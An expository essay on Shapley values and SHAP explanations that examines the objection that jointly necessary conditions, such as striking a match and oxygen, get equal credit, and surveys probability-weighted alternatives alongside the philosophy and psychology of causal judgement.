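# Shapley values and the equal credit given to necessary conditions: the objection and the probability-weighted alternatives

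## What is a Shapley value, and how does it explain a model's output?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, published it in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form coalitions and make binding agreements. According to the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games*, the question in that field is how to share a surplus fairly rather than which strategy to play. Some people in philanthropy now use the rule to divide credit for a project among its funders, and machine-learning practitioners use it to work out how much each input contributed to a model's prediction.

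The standard Shapley value gives equal credit to participants who were all necessary for a result. Some critics think this is a mistake. For example, a match needs both striking and oxygen to light, so each gets half the credit, but hardly anyone explaining why a match lit would mention the oxygen.

### Players, coalitions and the formula

The participants are the *players*. They are often people, but an event or a spreadsheet column can also be a player. Any subset of the players is a *coalition*, including the empty set and the full set. The *value function* v assigns to each coalition S the outcome v(S) that S would produce without the other players.

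A value function for n players needs a value for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, and most of these values are hypothetical. In practice we observe one group and one outcome, and have to supply the other values by experiment, estimate or assumption. The value function fully defines the game, so two situations with the same value function are the same game, even if they differ in other ways.

Suppose Ana and Ben sell prints at a market stall. Ana alone would earn 60 in a day, Ben alone would earn 20, and together they earn 100. How should they divide the 100?

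The *Shapley value* of a player is what that player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Ana and Ben can join in two orders. If Ana joins first, she adds 60, and Ben then raises the takings from 60 to 100, so he adds 40. If Ben joins first, he adds 20 and Ana adds 80. Ana's average is 70 and Ben's is 30. Each gets the amount they would have earned alone, plus half of the extra 20 that the two earn only by working together.

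For any number of players the formula is

φ(j) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

where φ(j) is the Shapley value of player j, n is the number of players, s is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain j. The last bracket is what j adds on joining S.

The factorials count the orders in which the players can arrive. The members of S can arrive before j in s! orders, the other n − s − 1 players can arrive after j in (n − s − 1)! orders, and all n players can arrive in n! orders. The fraction is therefore the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. With three players, j arrives first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third. When j is second, each of the other two players is first equally often, so the two coalitions with just one of these players get a weight of one sixth each.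 The average gives every order the same weight, however likely that order would be in practice.

Grouping the orders by coalition also reduces the number of computations from n! to around n · 2ⁿ, according to *The Shapley Value*, an American Mathematical Society column about splitting a bill. For ten players, that is about 10,000 computations instead of 3.6 million, though the number still grows exponentially as players are added.

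### The four axioms

Averaging over orders of arrival sounds reasonable, but so do plenty of other rules. The usual argument for this one runs through four axioms, which Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sets out along these lines:

- *Efficiency*: the shares sum to the total. In symbols, Σ φ(j) = v(N), where N is the set of all players.
- *Symmetry*: interchangeable players get the same. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
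- *Null player*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φ(j) = 0.
- *Additivity*: shares add across games. If the same players take part in two games with value functions v and w, each player's share in the combined game v + w is the sum of that player's shares in v and in w.

The average over joining orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The AMS column describes the proof of this as Shapley's great contribution, and as showing that his rule is the only fair way to divide a cost. "Fair" here has to mean "consistent with the axioms", so someone who rejects an axiom has no reason to accept the conclusion.

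The market stall example helps show what each axiom excludes. Each of the other rules in the table has some merit, but each violates one of the four axioms.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the total equally | 50 | 50 | Null player |
| Credit each with what the stall would lose without them | 80 | 40 | Efficiency |
| Credit each with what they add when Ana always comes first | 60 | 40 | Symmetry |
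| Scale 80 and 40 down until they sum to 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 | Additivity |
| Shapley value | 70 | 30 | None |

An equal split would pay Ana half even if Ben did all the selling. A fixed order of arrival would pay two sellers with identical figures differently, only because one of them always counts as the first. Scaling down can pay Ana more because of work she had no part in. Suppose Ben also earns 100 from a second job without Ana. If the two jobs are treated separately, Ana gets 66.7 from the first and nothing from the second. If they are treated as one game with a total of 200, she gets 72.7, which is 6 more. Under the Shapley value she gets 70 either way.

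Most people's first idea is to credit each person with what would be lost without them. Effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, call this counterfactual impact. The EA Forum's topic page *Shapley values* describes the Shapley value as, loosely, the average of an actor's counterfactual impact over each way the actors could have come together. It also warns that using counterfactual impact without this averaging can lead to double counting. At the stall, for example, Ana's 80 and Ben's 40 add up to 120, which is 20 more than there was to share.

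### From players to input features

A prediction model is a function f that takes a list of features and returns a number. To explain one prediction with Shapley values, an analyst treats the features as the players and the prediction as the total. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, describes such methods as setting up a cooperative game between a model's features and using the game's Shapley values to distribute influence among them.

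The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, though others had already applied Shapley values to models. Rozenfeld attributes SHAP's rapid rise to its grounding in established game theory, a fast method of computation that works with any model, and open-source code that its developers keep up to date. A SHAP value always concerns a single case. Sankaran (2026), in *SHAP Computation*, defines it for students as the contribution of one feature to the prediction f(x) for one sample x.

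The stall can open without Ben, but the model cannot run without a feature, because f needs a value for every input. The analyst therefore has to decide what the model's output would be when a feature is "absent", and this decision fixes the value function. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the general point in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense after specifying what the input should have been instead.

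One way to specify it is with a fixed *baseline*, a single reference input that supplies the value of every absent feature. Suppose a toy model prices a house, in thousands, at 2 per square metre, or 2.5 per square metre if the house has a garden. A house of 100 square metres with a garden is priced at 250. Let the baseline be a house of 60 square metres without a garden, which is priced at 120. The difference of 130 has to be divided between area and garden. With only the area present, the model prices 100 square metres without a garden at 200, which is 80 above the baseline. With only the garden present, it prices 60 square metres with a garden at 150, which is 30 above the baseline. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the stall example. Area adds 80 if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, for an average of 90. The garden adds 30 if it joins first and 50 if it joins second,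 for an average of 40. The explanation therefore splits the price of 250 into 120 for the baseline, 90 for the area and 40 for the garden.

The alternative is a *background distribution*, a set of reference inputs from which the analyst draws replacement values. For each coalition, the analyst evaluates the model many times and averages the outputs. Suppose the reference set is ten houses, three of which have gardens. To find the value for area alone, the analyst holds the area at 100 square metres and takes the garden entry from each of the ten houses. The model outputs 250 three times and 200 seven times, an average of 215. For the empty coalition, both features come from the reference houses, so the starting point is the model's average output over the set. Rozenfeld writes the result as f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φ(j), with φ₀ commonly defined as that average. With this definition, the SHAP values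 sum to the difference between this prediction and the average one, which is the efficiency axiom applied to a model.

Researchers disagree about which reference inputs from the background distribution should supply values for the absent features. The *marginal* average uses all of them, as with the ten houses, while the *conditional* average uses only those that match the present features. Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is one half, so there is one half to distribute. Under the marginal average the first input gets all of it. Under the conditional average each input gets a quarter, even though the model ignores the second, because every reference input whose second entry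 is 1 also has 1 as its first entry.

That doesn't violate the null-player axiom because, as both Janzing and colleagues and Rozenfeld note, the axioms hold for the value function, and the conditional average produces a value function in which the second input does add something. The axioms guarantee nothing about f itself. Lundberg and Lee had proposed the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute; Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity. Rozenfeld agrees, but lists researchers who prefer the conditional average and others who would choose based on whether one wants to study the model or the data. For the narrower question of what a model does with its inputs, the example with the ignored feature is an argument for the marginal average that seems hard to rebut. However, the marginal average can require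 running the model on impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, and the model's output there may mean very little.

The comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* notes that Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of the conditions in their uniqueness theorem because they held that the theorem did not need it. According to the comment, symmetry is the condition that would effectively prevent prior or outside knowledge about a problem from influencing the explanation. A cause's rarity in the world at large would be outside knowledge of this kind, unless the analyst has already built it into the value function.

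### The objection from probability

On September 28, 2024, James Stephen Brown, who writes about game theory and moral philosophy, posted *An Interactive Shapley Value Explainer* on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in rationality and artificial intelligence. In the comments underneath, a user called Cubefox praised the explainer and then raised what looked to them like a fundamental problem. Shapley values ignore probabilities, Cubefox wrote, and so they treat all necessary conditions as equally important. (A *necessary condition*, in the language of games, is a player without whom every coalition is worth zero.)

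In one of Cubefox's two examples, an operation needs both a surgeon and a nurse, and the patient dies if either is missing. The Shapley value gives them equal credit. But another nurse could probably step in if the nurse fell ill, while the hospital might well have to postpone the operation if it lost the surgeon. Cubefox concluded that the surgeon contributes more, because it was less likely beforehand that anyone would fill the surgeon's role.

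The other example is a match that lights only if somebody strikes it and there is oxygen in the air, so striking and oxygen also get half the credit each. It seemed clear to Cubefox that the striking was the main cause, because people strike matches comparatively rarely, while the air almost always contains oxygen.

Cubefox treats these as one problem, but they rest on somewhat different facts. The match case depends on how often a condition holds (its *prior probability*), while the operation case depends on how likely it is that someone else would have filled a role if the person in it had been absent. A surgeon who is on duty every day of the year has a high prior probability of being present, but may still be very hard to replace.

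Cubefox proposed weighting the contributions by "something like the inverse of their prior probabilities", but gave no figures. For example, if striking has a prior probability of 0.01 and oxygen has one of 0.999, the inverses are 100 and about 1, so striking would get nearly all the weight.

This is a forum comment of a few paragraphs, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished theory. It contains no formula and leaves open whether the weighted shares would still add up to the total. Later in the thread, Cubefox guessed that someone who fully understood why the Shapley value averages over permutations should be able to find a proper probability weighting, but admitted to lacking that understanding.

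The ideas in the comment predate it, and others have formalized some of them. Cubefox mentioned that George Bridgewater, a user of the EA Forum, had made a very similar complaint several years earlier, without tracing it to missing probabilities. Philosophers have long argued over what separates a cause from a mere background condition. Game theorists have weighted versions of the Shapley value, in which some players count for more than others. In machine learning, Rozenfeld describes two proposals from 2020, asymmetric Shapley values and causal Shapley values, that adjust the weights on the marginal contributions according to what the analyst knows about which features cause which. A third, Shapley Flow, assigns credit to the causal links between features instead of to the features. These methods can capture both direct and indirect effects of a feature, but Rozenfeld notes that they give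 up the symmetry axiom to do so.

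## Why do jointly necessary conditions receive equal credit?

The lit match is a two-player game in which v is 1 for striking and oxygen together and 0 for every other coalition. Whichever of the two joins second adds the whole 1, so each averages one half over the two possible orders. The prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.999 don't affect this calculation, because v records what each coalition would produce, not how often it forms.

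Oxygen's half of the credit comes entirely from the order in which a match is struck in a vacuum and air is added afterwards. This order almost never occurs, but the Shapley value gives it the same weight as the usual order, in which the air is there first.

### All-or-nothing games

The result holds for any number of factors. Take a group T with t members, and let a coalition be worth 1 if it contains the whole of T and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, work out the shares by asking which member of T arrives last. Their proof also covers players with unequal weights, but with equal weights it comes down to four steps:

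1. A player outside T never changes what a coalition is worth, so that player adds 0 in every order and gets nothing.
2. A member of T adds 1 if all the other members have already arrived, and 0 otherwise. In every order, then, exactly one member adds 1, namely the last to arrive.
3. Take any order in which member i is the last of T, and let i swap places with another member j. Now j is last. A second swap restores the original order, so the orders with i last pair off with the orders with j last, and there are equally many of each.
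4. Every order has the same weight, so each member is last in a fraction 1/t of them, and each member's share is 1/t.

A critic can object to the fourth step, which turns a count of orders into a share of credit by weighting the orders equally. Steps 1 to 3 only count the orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines the rule by this average over random orders.

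### Necessary players in any game

Most outcomes are not all or nothing, and most games have players who help without being necessary. Necessary players still receive equal credit in these games. Béal and Navarro (2020), in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies*, prove that any two necessary players are interchangeable in the sense of the symmetry axiom. Let i and j be necessary, and let S be any coalition that contains neither. S ∪ {i} lacks j and S ∪ {j} lacks i, so both are worth 0. Since this holds for every S, i and j satisfy the condition in the symmetry axiom, and therefore φ(i) = φ(j).

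The proof holds whatever the other players contribute. Suppose a lit match gives off 1 unit of heat, or 10 units if there is kindling next to it. Striking and oxygen are still both necessary for any heat, while kindling only increases the amount. Kindling adds 9 units when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so it gets 3. Striking and oxygen split the remaining 7 equally, getting 3.5 each.

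Someone who thinks half is too much credit for oxygen will probably like this even less, since oxygen now gets more than the kindling. More generally, if no coalition has a negative worth, a necessary player gets at least as much credit as any other player. A coalition that has another player k but lacks the necessary player i is worth 0, so adding i to a coalition that contains neither of them always raises its worth by at least as much as adding k would.

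The size of the equal shares depends on how many players are necessary. In one of Shapley's economic examples, peasants work a landlord's cornfield, and there is no crop without him. If one peasant can bring in a harvest of 6 and two can bring in 9, the landlord adds 0, 6 or 9, depending on whether he joins first, second or third. His share is the average, 5, and each peasant gets 2. If the crop instead fails unless both peasants work, all three players are necessary and each gets 3, although the full harvest is still 9.

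### Dividends

Every Shapley value has the same structure as the split at the market stall, where Ana and Ben shared the extra 20 from working together equally. That 20 is the *dividend* of the pair, the part of the outcome that a coalition produces jointly, beyond what its smaller subsets produce. The idea comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose procedure of 1959 Kalai and Samet describe. Each single player's dividend is what that player is worth alone. For a larger coalition S,

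Δ(S) = v(S) − Σ Δ(R)

where the sum runs over all the smaller non-empty coalitions R inside S. Moving the sum to the other side shows that v(S) is the total of all the dividends produced by S and its subsets. In other words, every game is a sum of all-or-nothing games, one for each coalition, scaled by that coalition's dividend. The stall is an all-or-nothing game worth 60 that needs only Ana, plus one worth 20 that needs only Ben, plus one worth 20 that needs both.

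The rest follows from the additivity axiom. Shares add across games, and in each all-or-nothing game the members split the total equally, so

φ(j) = Σ Δ(S) / s

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains j, and s is the size of S.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) illustrates this with a three-player example. Player 1 scores 0 alone but raises any team it joins to the maximum score of 10. Players 2 and 3 each score 7 alone and also score 7 together.

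| Coalition | Worth | Dividend | Share per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | −7 | −3.5 |
| All three | 10 | −3 | −1 |

The last column adds up to 2 for player 1 and 4 each for players 2 and 3. The joint dividend of players 2 and 3 is negative because they duplicate each other's work and score 7 together instead of 14. The rule splits negative dividends equally too.

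The same thing happens in explanations of models. In the toy house-price model, area and garden had a joint dividend of 20, and each feature got 10 of it. The garden and the extra area are both necessary for the 20, even though the garden is not a necessary condition for the house's price, so the rule treats them as it treats striking and oxygen. An objection to the equal split for the match therefore also applies to every SHAP value that includes an interaction between features.

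### How much of the symmetry axiom is needed?

Dividends also provide a short proof that only one rule satisfies the four axioms. In an all-or-nothing game with a total of c, outsiders get nothing by the null-player axiom, the members' shares add up to c by efficiency, and those shares are equal by symmetry, so each of the t members gets c/t. Every game is a sum of such games, so additivity determines each player's share in any game.

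This proof applies symmetry only to players who are necessary in the game at hand. Béal and Navarro point out that a narrower axiom, *equal treatment of necessary players*, which covers only those players, can therefore replace symmetry. Together with the other three axioms, it still uniquely determines the Shapley value. The same substitution works in H. Peyton Young's well-known 1985 derivation of the Shapley value and in derivations of some rival rules, such as equal division of the total among all players.

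The uniqueness proof uses symmetry only to give necessary players equal credit. Making an exception for the match example would therefore be more than a small fix, because it would remove an assumption the proof needs.

The substitution fails in some other derivations, and Béal and Navarro construct a rule that shows why. The rule multiplies what each player would earn alone by a fixed weight for that player, leaves the rest of v unchanged, and then computes the Shapley value. In a game with two necessary players, nobody earns anything alone, so the weights have no effect and the two get equal shares. But suppose two sellers would each earn 50 alone and 100 together, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.8. The rule reduces their solo earnings to 25 and 40 and pays them 42.5 and 57.5, even though the sellers are interchangeable. It satisfies efficiency, additivity, and two further conditions on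 how shares respond to higher worths. The narrower axiom therefore can't replace symmetry in derivations that rest on those conditions alone, such as one for a broad family of rules that divide each newcomer's contribution among the players who have already arrived. The rule doesn't contradict the Shapley result because it violates the null-player axiom: a seller who never adds anything could still get paid.

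Béal and Navarro also consider requiring only that two necessary players' shares have the same sign. Together with the other axioms, this requirement allows exactly the rules that split each dividend in proportion to fixed positive weights.

### A finding or a convention?

Necessary players provably have equal Shapley values, but whether they deserve equal credit depends on whether we should accept the symmetry axiom in a given case. The axiom applies whenever two players add the same value to every coalition that contains neither, so anyone who relies on it assumes that v already includes every difference between the players that should affect their credit.

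Kalai and Samet think this assumption is unrealistic in many applications. In their first example, which has the same value function as the match example, two players can make a profit of 1 together and nothing separately. The project may need more effort from one player, or one may represent far more people than the other, but v includes neither fact. A critic can respond by adding the missing fact to v or by giving up symmetry. Either change could in principle account for how common a condition is.

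Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, reaches a similar view from the study of cause and effect. Weitze takes two causes that act one after the other, and separates what each would have done alone from what they produce jointly. Each cause must get full credit for its own part. The joint part can go to either cause or be divided between them in any proportion, because it would not have occurred without both. On this account, attribution methods differ mostly in how they divide the joint part, and the Shapley value splits it equally. But versions of the Shapley value can differ on indirect effects. If an advertisement works partly by leading people to see a second advertisement, one version splits this indirect effect equally between the two, and another gives all of it to the second.

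Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit a cause could get. If neither seller's presence at the stall affects the other's, Ana's range is 60 to 80 and Ben's is 20 to 40. For the match, the whole effect is joint, so each factor's range is 0 to 1. Giving all the credit to the striking, giving it all to the oxygen, and splitting it evenly are equally admissible.

Weitze still excludes some rules by requiring, among other things, that a cause with no effect gets no credit. This rules out the advertising industry's habit of crediting whichever advertisement a customer saw last. But the requirements don't include splitting joint effects equally, and how much this matters varies. In Weitze's reanalysis of an experiment on early-childhood programmes, the ranges were narrow because the design removed most joint effects, while in a framing experiment they were wide.

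Weitze also allows unequal weights on the joining orders when there is reason to think one order more plausible. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives a medical example. Doctors almost always examine a patient before taking an X-ray, but SHAP gives the reverse order equal weight and can therefore underestimate what physical exams contribute in practice. By the same reasoning, the order in which oxygen is present before the match is struck should get nearly all the weight, so striking should get nearly all the credit.

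Nuño Sempere defends ignoring the order in which contributors act in *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, a 2019 post on the EA Forum. Suppose Alice and Bob each have to give $1,000 for a project to go ahead. If the credit goes to whoever completes the funding, Alice will wait for Bob to donate and then claim the whole result. Or suppose a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity then sends reminders that bring people in. An evaluator might credit the charity with all the extra vaccinations, or credit the government with them if the reminders were ready before the clinics. The Shapley value gives the same answer in either order because, in Sempere's words, it "doesn't leave variables in the background".

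I find this argument persuasive for donors and governments, who can choose when to act and will respond to how others assign credit. It is much weaker for the match, because oxygen can do neither, and many people want an explanation to treat the oxygen as background.

Some of Sempere's other examples support efficiency more than equality. Alice and Bob can fund a joint project worth 15, or each fund a separate one worth 10. If both go by counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can claim the full 15, and the total value is 5 lower than it could have been. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 from the joint project, so they choose the separate ones. But an unequal split would have worked just as well, because however the 15 is divided, at least one of them gets 7.5 or less and has reason to choose a separate project.

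Sempere also acknowledges that equal shares depend on how one counts the players. In a version of the vaccination case with made-up numbers, the clinics alone would reach 3 million people and the reminders add another 500,000. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets half of the extra, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh, or about 45,000, although the same people did the same things. Likewise, oxygen's share of the credit for the lit match falls from a half to a third if the friction and the dry match head count as separate conditions.

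Béal and Navarro prove that no efficient rule can avoid this by giving every necessary group the same total, whatever its size. In a game where every player is necessary, each pair of players is a necessary group, and so is each player alone. If a pair must get the same total as one of its members, the other member gets nothing. This applies to every player, so all the shares are zero and can't sum to 1, as efficiency requires.

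Effective altruists have also objected that the Shapley value is just one solution to a bargaining problem and no better than the others for people who share the same goals. To compute it, those people need to know what every coalition could achieve, including the full group. Anyone who knows this usually also knows the best plan for the group, and can simply follow it.

For example, two people can do a project worth 10,000 together, but one of them could make 6,000 elsewhere. An even split would pay her 5,000, so she would leave, and the pair would be 4,000 worse off. Once v includes her outside option, the Shapley value gives her 8,000 and her partner 2,000, so she stays. However, she would also stay for 6,001, so a rule that gave her partner nearly all of the surplus would also keep her.

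People also use credit to decide whom to fund or which projects to copy. If a rule gave the whole surplus to one arbitrarily chosen contributor, funders would look for more people like that contributor. This seems a good reason to avoid arbitrary rules, but it doesn't favour equal shares over shares that reflect how hard each contributor is to find, which might well be more useful to a funder.

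## Is striking the match more of a cause than the oxygen?

Most people would probably agree with Cubefox that striking the match was the main cause of the flame. They could mean that the striking contributed more to the flame than the oxygen did, or only that the striking is the part worth mentioning. Philosophers have argued about judgements like this since at least the 1840s, and psychologists have spent several decades measuring when people make them.

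### Causes and mere conditions

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together produce it, and that we have no philosophical right to call only one of them the cause. If a man dies after eating a certain dish, people say the dish killed him, although he might have survived it in better health. Mill thought people choose which condition to name according to the purpose of the conversation. They often pick the one that came last, which would favour the striking over the oxygen that was already there.

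The American philosopher David Lewis took a similar view in "Causation" (1973). Roughly, he held that an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Striking the match and the presence of oxygen both pass this test. Lewis noted that people like to single out one cause and call the others conditions, but his theory did not try to explain how they choose, because he wanted to know what makes something a cause at all.

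Neither Mill's view nor Lewis's implies that necessary conditions contribute equal amounts. Mill denied that any one condition has a better claim than the others to be called the cause, and Lewis's test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Assigning half the credit to striking the match and half to the oxygen still requires the symmetry axiom. But anyone who agrees with Mill and Lewis has little reason to object when a formula treats the two alike.

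H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal scholars at Oxford, disagreed with Mill in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that courts decide what caused a fire or an injury using principles that ordinary people share. People treat a condition as a cause if it departs from the normal course of things in that setting, or if it is a free and deliberate human act. They treat whatever is normally present, whether or not anything goes wrong, as a mere condition.

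Oxygen is a mere condition of most fires. But suppose a factory keeps oxygen out of a chamber during a process that gives off sparks. If air leaks in and a fire starts, people will say that the oxygen caused it, and hardly anyone will mention the sparks.

Hart and Honoré can point out that people's choices in this case follow a rule, since they pick the abnormal factor as the cause in both settings. A follower of Mill can reply that the chemistry is the same in both, so which factor we call the cause must depend on something outside the fire. The Shapley value gives the spark and the oxygen half the credit each in both settings.

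Striking the match also differs from the oxygen in several ways at once. The strike is rare, brief and deliberate, while the oxygen is common and permanent, and nobody put it there. We can't tell from an intuition about the match which of these differences matters, and Cubefox's proposal concerns only rarity.

### Imagining how things could have gone

In "Norm theory" (1986), Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings to mind, and that an abnormal event mostly brings to mind more normal versions of itself. It is easy to imagine nobody striking the match, but much harder to imagine a room without oxygen. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) quotes Kahneman's condition that a cause must be an event that "could easily have been otherwise", and turns a related idea into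 a formal requirement for attributions.

In "Cause and Norm" (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe extended the idea from what usually happens to what ought to happen. They argued that people attend to alternatives in which things go as they should, because these show what they might usefully change.

Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock then formalized the theory in "Graded Causation and Defaults" (2015). Morris, Phillips and colleagues explain it in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019). To check whether a factor was necessary, we consider a *witness world* in which it is absent. The factor counts as a cause only if its witness world is more normal than the actual world. If two factors qualify, the one with the more normal witness world is more of a cause.

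In the witness world for striking, the match sits unstruck in ordinary air, which is more normal than what happened. In the witness world for oxygen, somebody strikes a match in a vacuum, which is less normal. Striking therefore qualifies as a cause and oxygen does not. This matches Cubefox's ordering, but the theory only ranks causes and doesn't assign them numbers. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that the theory's rankings don't match people's judgements in several variations on a simple scenario, and suggests repairing the theory with the idea that causal attributions partly reflect responsibility.

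### The sampling model

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a model that does produce numbers. Let C be the factor in question, A the other factor and E the outcome, and suppose that all three occurred. To judge how far C caused E, a person repeats the following steps many times:

1. Imagine a situation in which C is either present or absent. C is present with probability P(C), so normal situations come to mind more often.
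2. If C is absent, keep everything else as it actually was and check whether E disappears. If it does, score 1. This tests whether C was *necessary*.
3. If C is present, let everything else vary as it normally does and check whether E occurs. If it does, score 1. This tests whether C is *robustly sufficient*, meaning that it would still have produced E if the circumstances had been a little different.

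The causal strength of C, written κ(C), is the average score:

κ(C) = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

In a conjunction, E needs both factors. C was certainly necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only when A is also present, so its sufficiency is P(A). Then

κ(C) = (1 − P(C)) + P(C) × P(A) = 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A))

For the match, we can start with oxygen and 1,000 imagined situations. In about one, there is no oxygen and the struck match fails to light, which scores 1. The other 999 have oxygen, but whether anyone strikes the match now varies as usual. Somebody does in about ten of these, which adds 10. The total is about 11 out of 1,000, so oxygen's κ is about 0.011.

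In about 990 of the 1,000 situations, nobody strikes the match. The oxygen stays in place and nothing lights, so all 990 score. In the other ten, somebody strikes the match, and these score too because there is nearly always oxygen. Striking therefore has a κ of 0.99999.

By the same formula, people should always rate the rarer of two necessary causes higher, because κ(C) − κ(A) equals P(A) − P(C), which is positive whenever C is the rarer one. If the two priors are swapped, as they roughly are in the factory, oxygen gets 0.99999 and the spark gets 0.011, so the model reproduces Hart and Honoré's reversal.

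In a disjunction, either factor is enough for E. If both occurred, C was not necessary, because A would have produced E anyway. But C is always sufficient. The formula then becomes

κ(C) = (1 − P(C)) × 0 + P(C) × 1 = P(C)

so people should rate the rarer cause *lower*. Suppose a campfire would have caught from either of two sparks, one with a prior probability of 0.1 and the other with 0.9. Their causal strengths are also 0.1 and 0.9. The Shapley value gives each spark half, just as it does for two necessary causes. Weighting by the inverse of the prior, as Cubefox suggested, would give the rare spark nine times the weight of the common one, which is the opposite of what the sampling model predicts.

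κ is not a way of sharing out credit. Two necessary causes with priors of 0.5 each get 0.75, which adds up to 1.5, and two that are certain to occur each get 1. A rule that divides a fixed total can copy the order of these scores but not the scores themselves.

The gap between striking and oxygen also comes entirely from the third step, where the other factor varies. If that step also held the other factor at its actual value, both causes would be sufficient as well as necessary and would get a κ of 1. So if we consider only the circumstances of this particular match, the model rates the two causes equally, as Mill did.

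Icard and colleagues motivate their formula with the idea that people draw samples in their heads, but their experiments test only the formula, and they don't claim to have shown that the sampling happens. They interpret P(C) as a mixture of how common a factor is and how far it conforms to rules, and leave open how people combine the two.

### Rare events and broken rules

In a conjunction, the formula implies that C should seem less of a cause when the other factor is rare. Icard and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment that fits this. A player wins if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a threshold, which is 2 in one version and 11 in the other. People were less inclined to say that the player won because of the coin when the threshold was 11. The formula gives the coin 0.99 in the first version and 0.51 in the second. When either the coin or the dice would have been enough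 to win, the difference disappeared, which also fits.

No earlier study had tested whether people rate a rarer cause lower in a disjunction. Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 480 people recruited online. Each participant read one short story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a certain factor had caused the outcome.

The first experiment varied whether someone broke a rule. In one story, Billy and Suzy both walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Versions of the story differed in whether Billy was supposed to be there and whether the detector needed two people or just one. The second experiment varied rarity. A professor needs approval for new computers from both of two committees in some versions and from either one in others. The budget committee approves applications "almost always" or "almost never". Both committees approve, and the professor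 gets the computers. After excluding people who failed questions about the story, Icard and colleagues analysed 426 responses in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

| What varied | Structure | Rating if abnormal | Rating if normal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 | +2.24 |
| Rule-breaking | Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 | −0.93 |
| Rarity | Both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 | +1.00 |
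| Rarity | Either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 | −0.78 |

All four differences went in the predicted direction and were statistically significant. But only the lower two rows are relevant to the match, since oxygen breaks no rules. In the conjunctions, rarity made less than half as much difference as rule-breaking, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different stories. People also gave the common committee an average of 4.58, above the middle of the scale, so they seemed to regard a common necessary factor as a cause, but less of a cause than a rare one.

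The distinction matters because much of the research on abnormal causes varies rules rather than frequencies. In a well-known story, a receptionist keeps pens for the administrative staff. A professor and an administrator each take one, and later she has none left to write down an important message. People tend to blame the shortage on the professor if professors aren't allowed to take pens, and less so if they are allowed. In the story, both groups usually take pens, so frequency can't explain the difference. In another version, professors always took pens and administrators never did, but people still tended to name the professor, whereas weighting by inverse prior would have given more credit to the administrator.

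Some psychologists attribute such findings to blame, arguing that people dislike what the professor did and exaggerate its effects. This could explain the first row of the table but not easily the second, where rule-breakers seemed *less* causal. Blame may still have some influence. In the first experiment, breaking a rule raised the ratings least in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people didn't want to credit a wrongdoer with it.

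The effect of rarity also has limits. Kirfel and Lagnado's *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* took into account what the people in the stories knew, and its results favoured the sampling model over a rival. But an action's rarity no longer mattered when the action made the outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

### How much does rarity matter?

Morris and colleagues tested a fuller range of probabilities than "almost never" and "almost always". In their casino game, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. Pictures of the boxes showed the chance of drawing each winning colour, which varied from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 100 combinations. Joe always won, and 999 people gave a total of 4,964 ratings of how much the green ball had caused his win.

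This experiment comes closer to isolating rarity than the match example does, because both causes are draws from a box and neither breaks a rule. On average, people rated the green ball more of a cause when it was rarer and less of a cause when the blue ball was rarer. But the relationship was far from linear. Varying the chance of drawing green between 0.3 and 0.8 made little difference. When green went from very likely to certain, its rating dropped sharply to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas extending the trend from the other conditions would give 0.41 to 0.44. When blue became certain, green's rating jumped to 0.70, instead of the expected 0.53 to 0.55.

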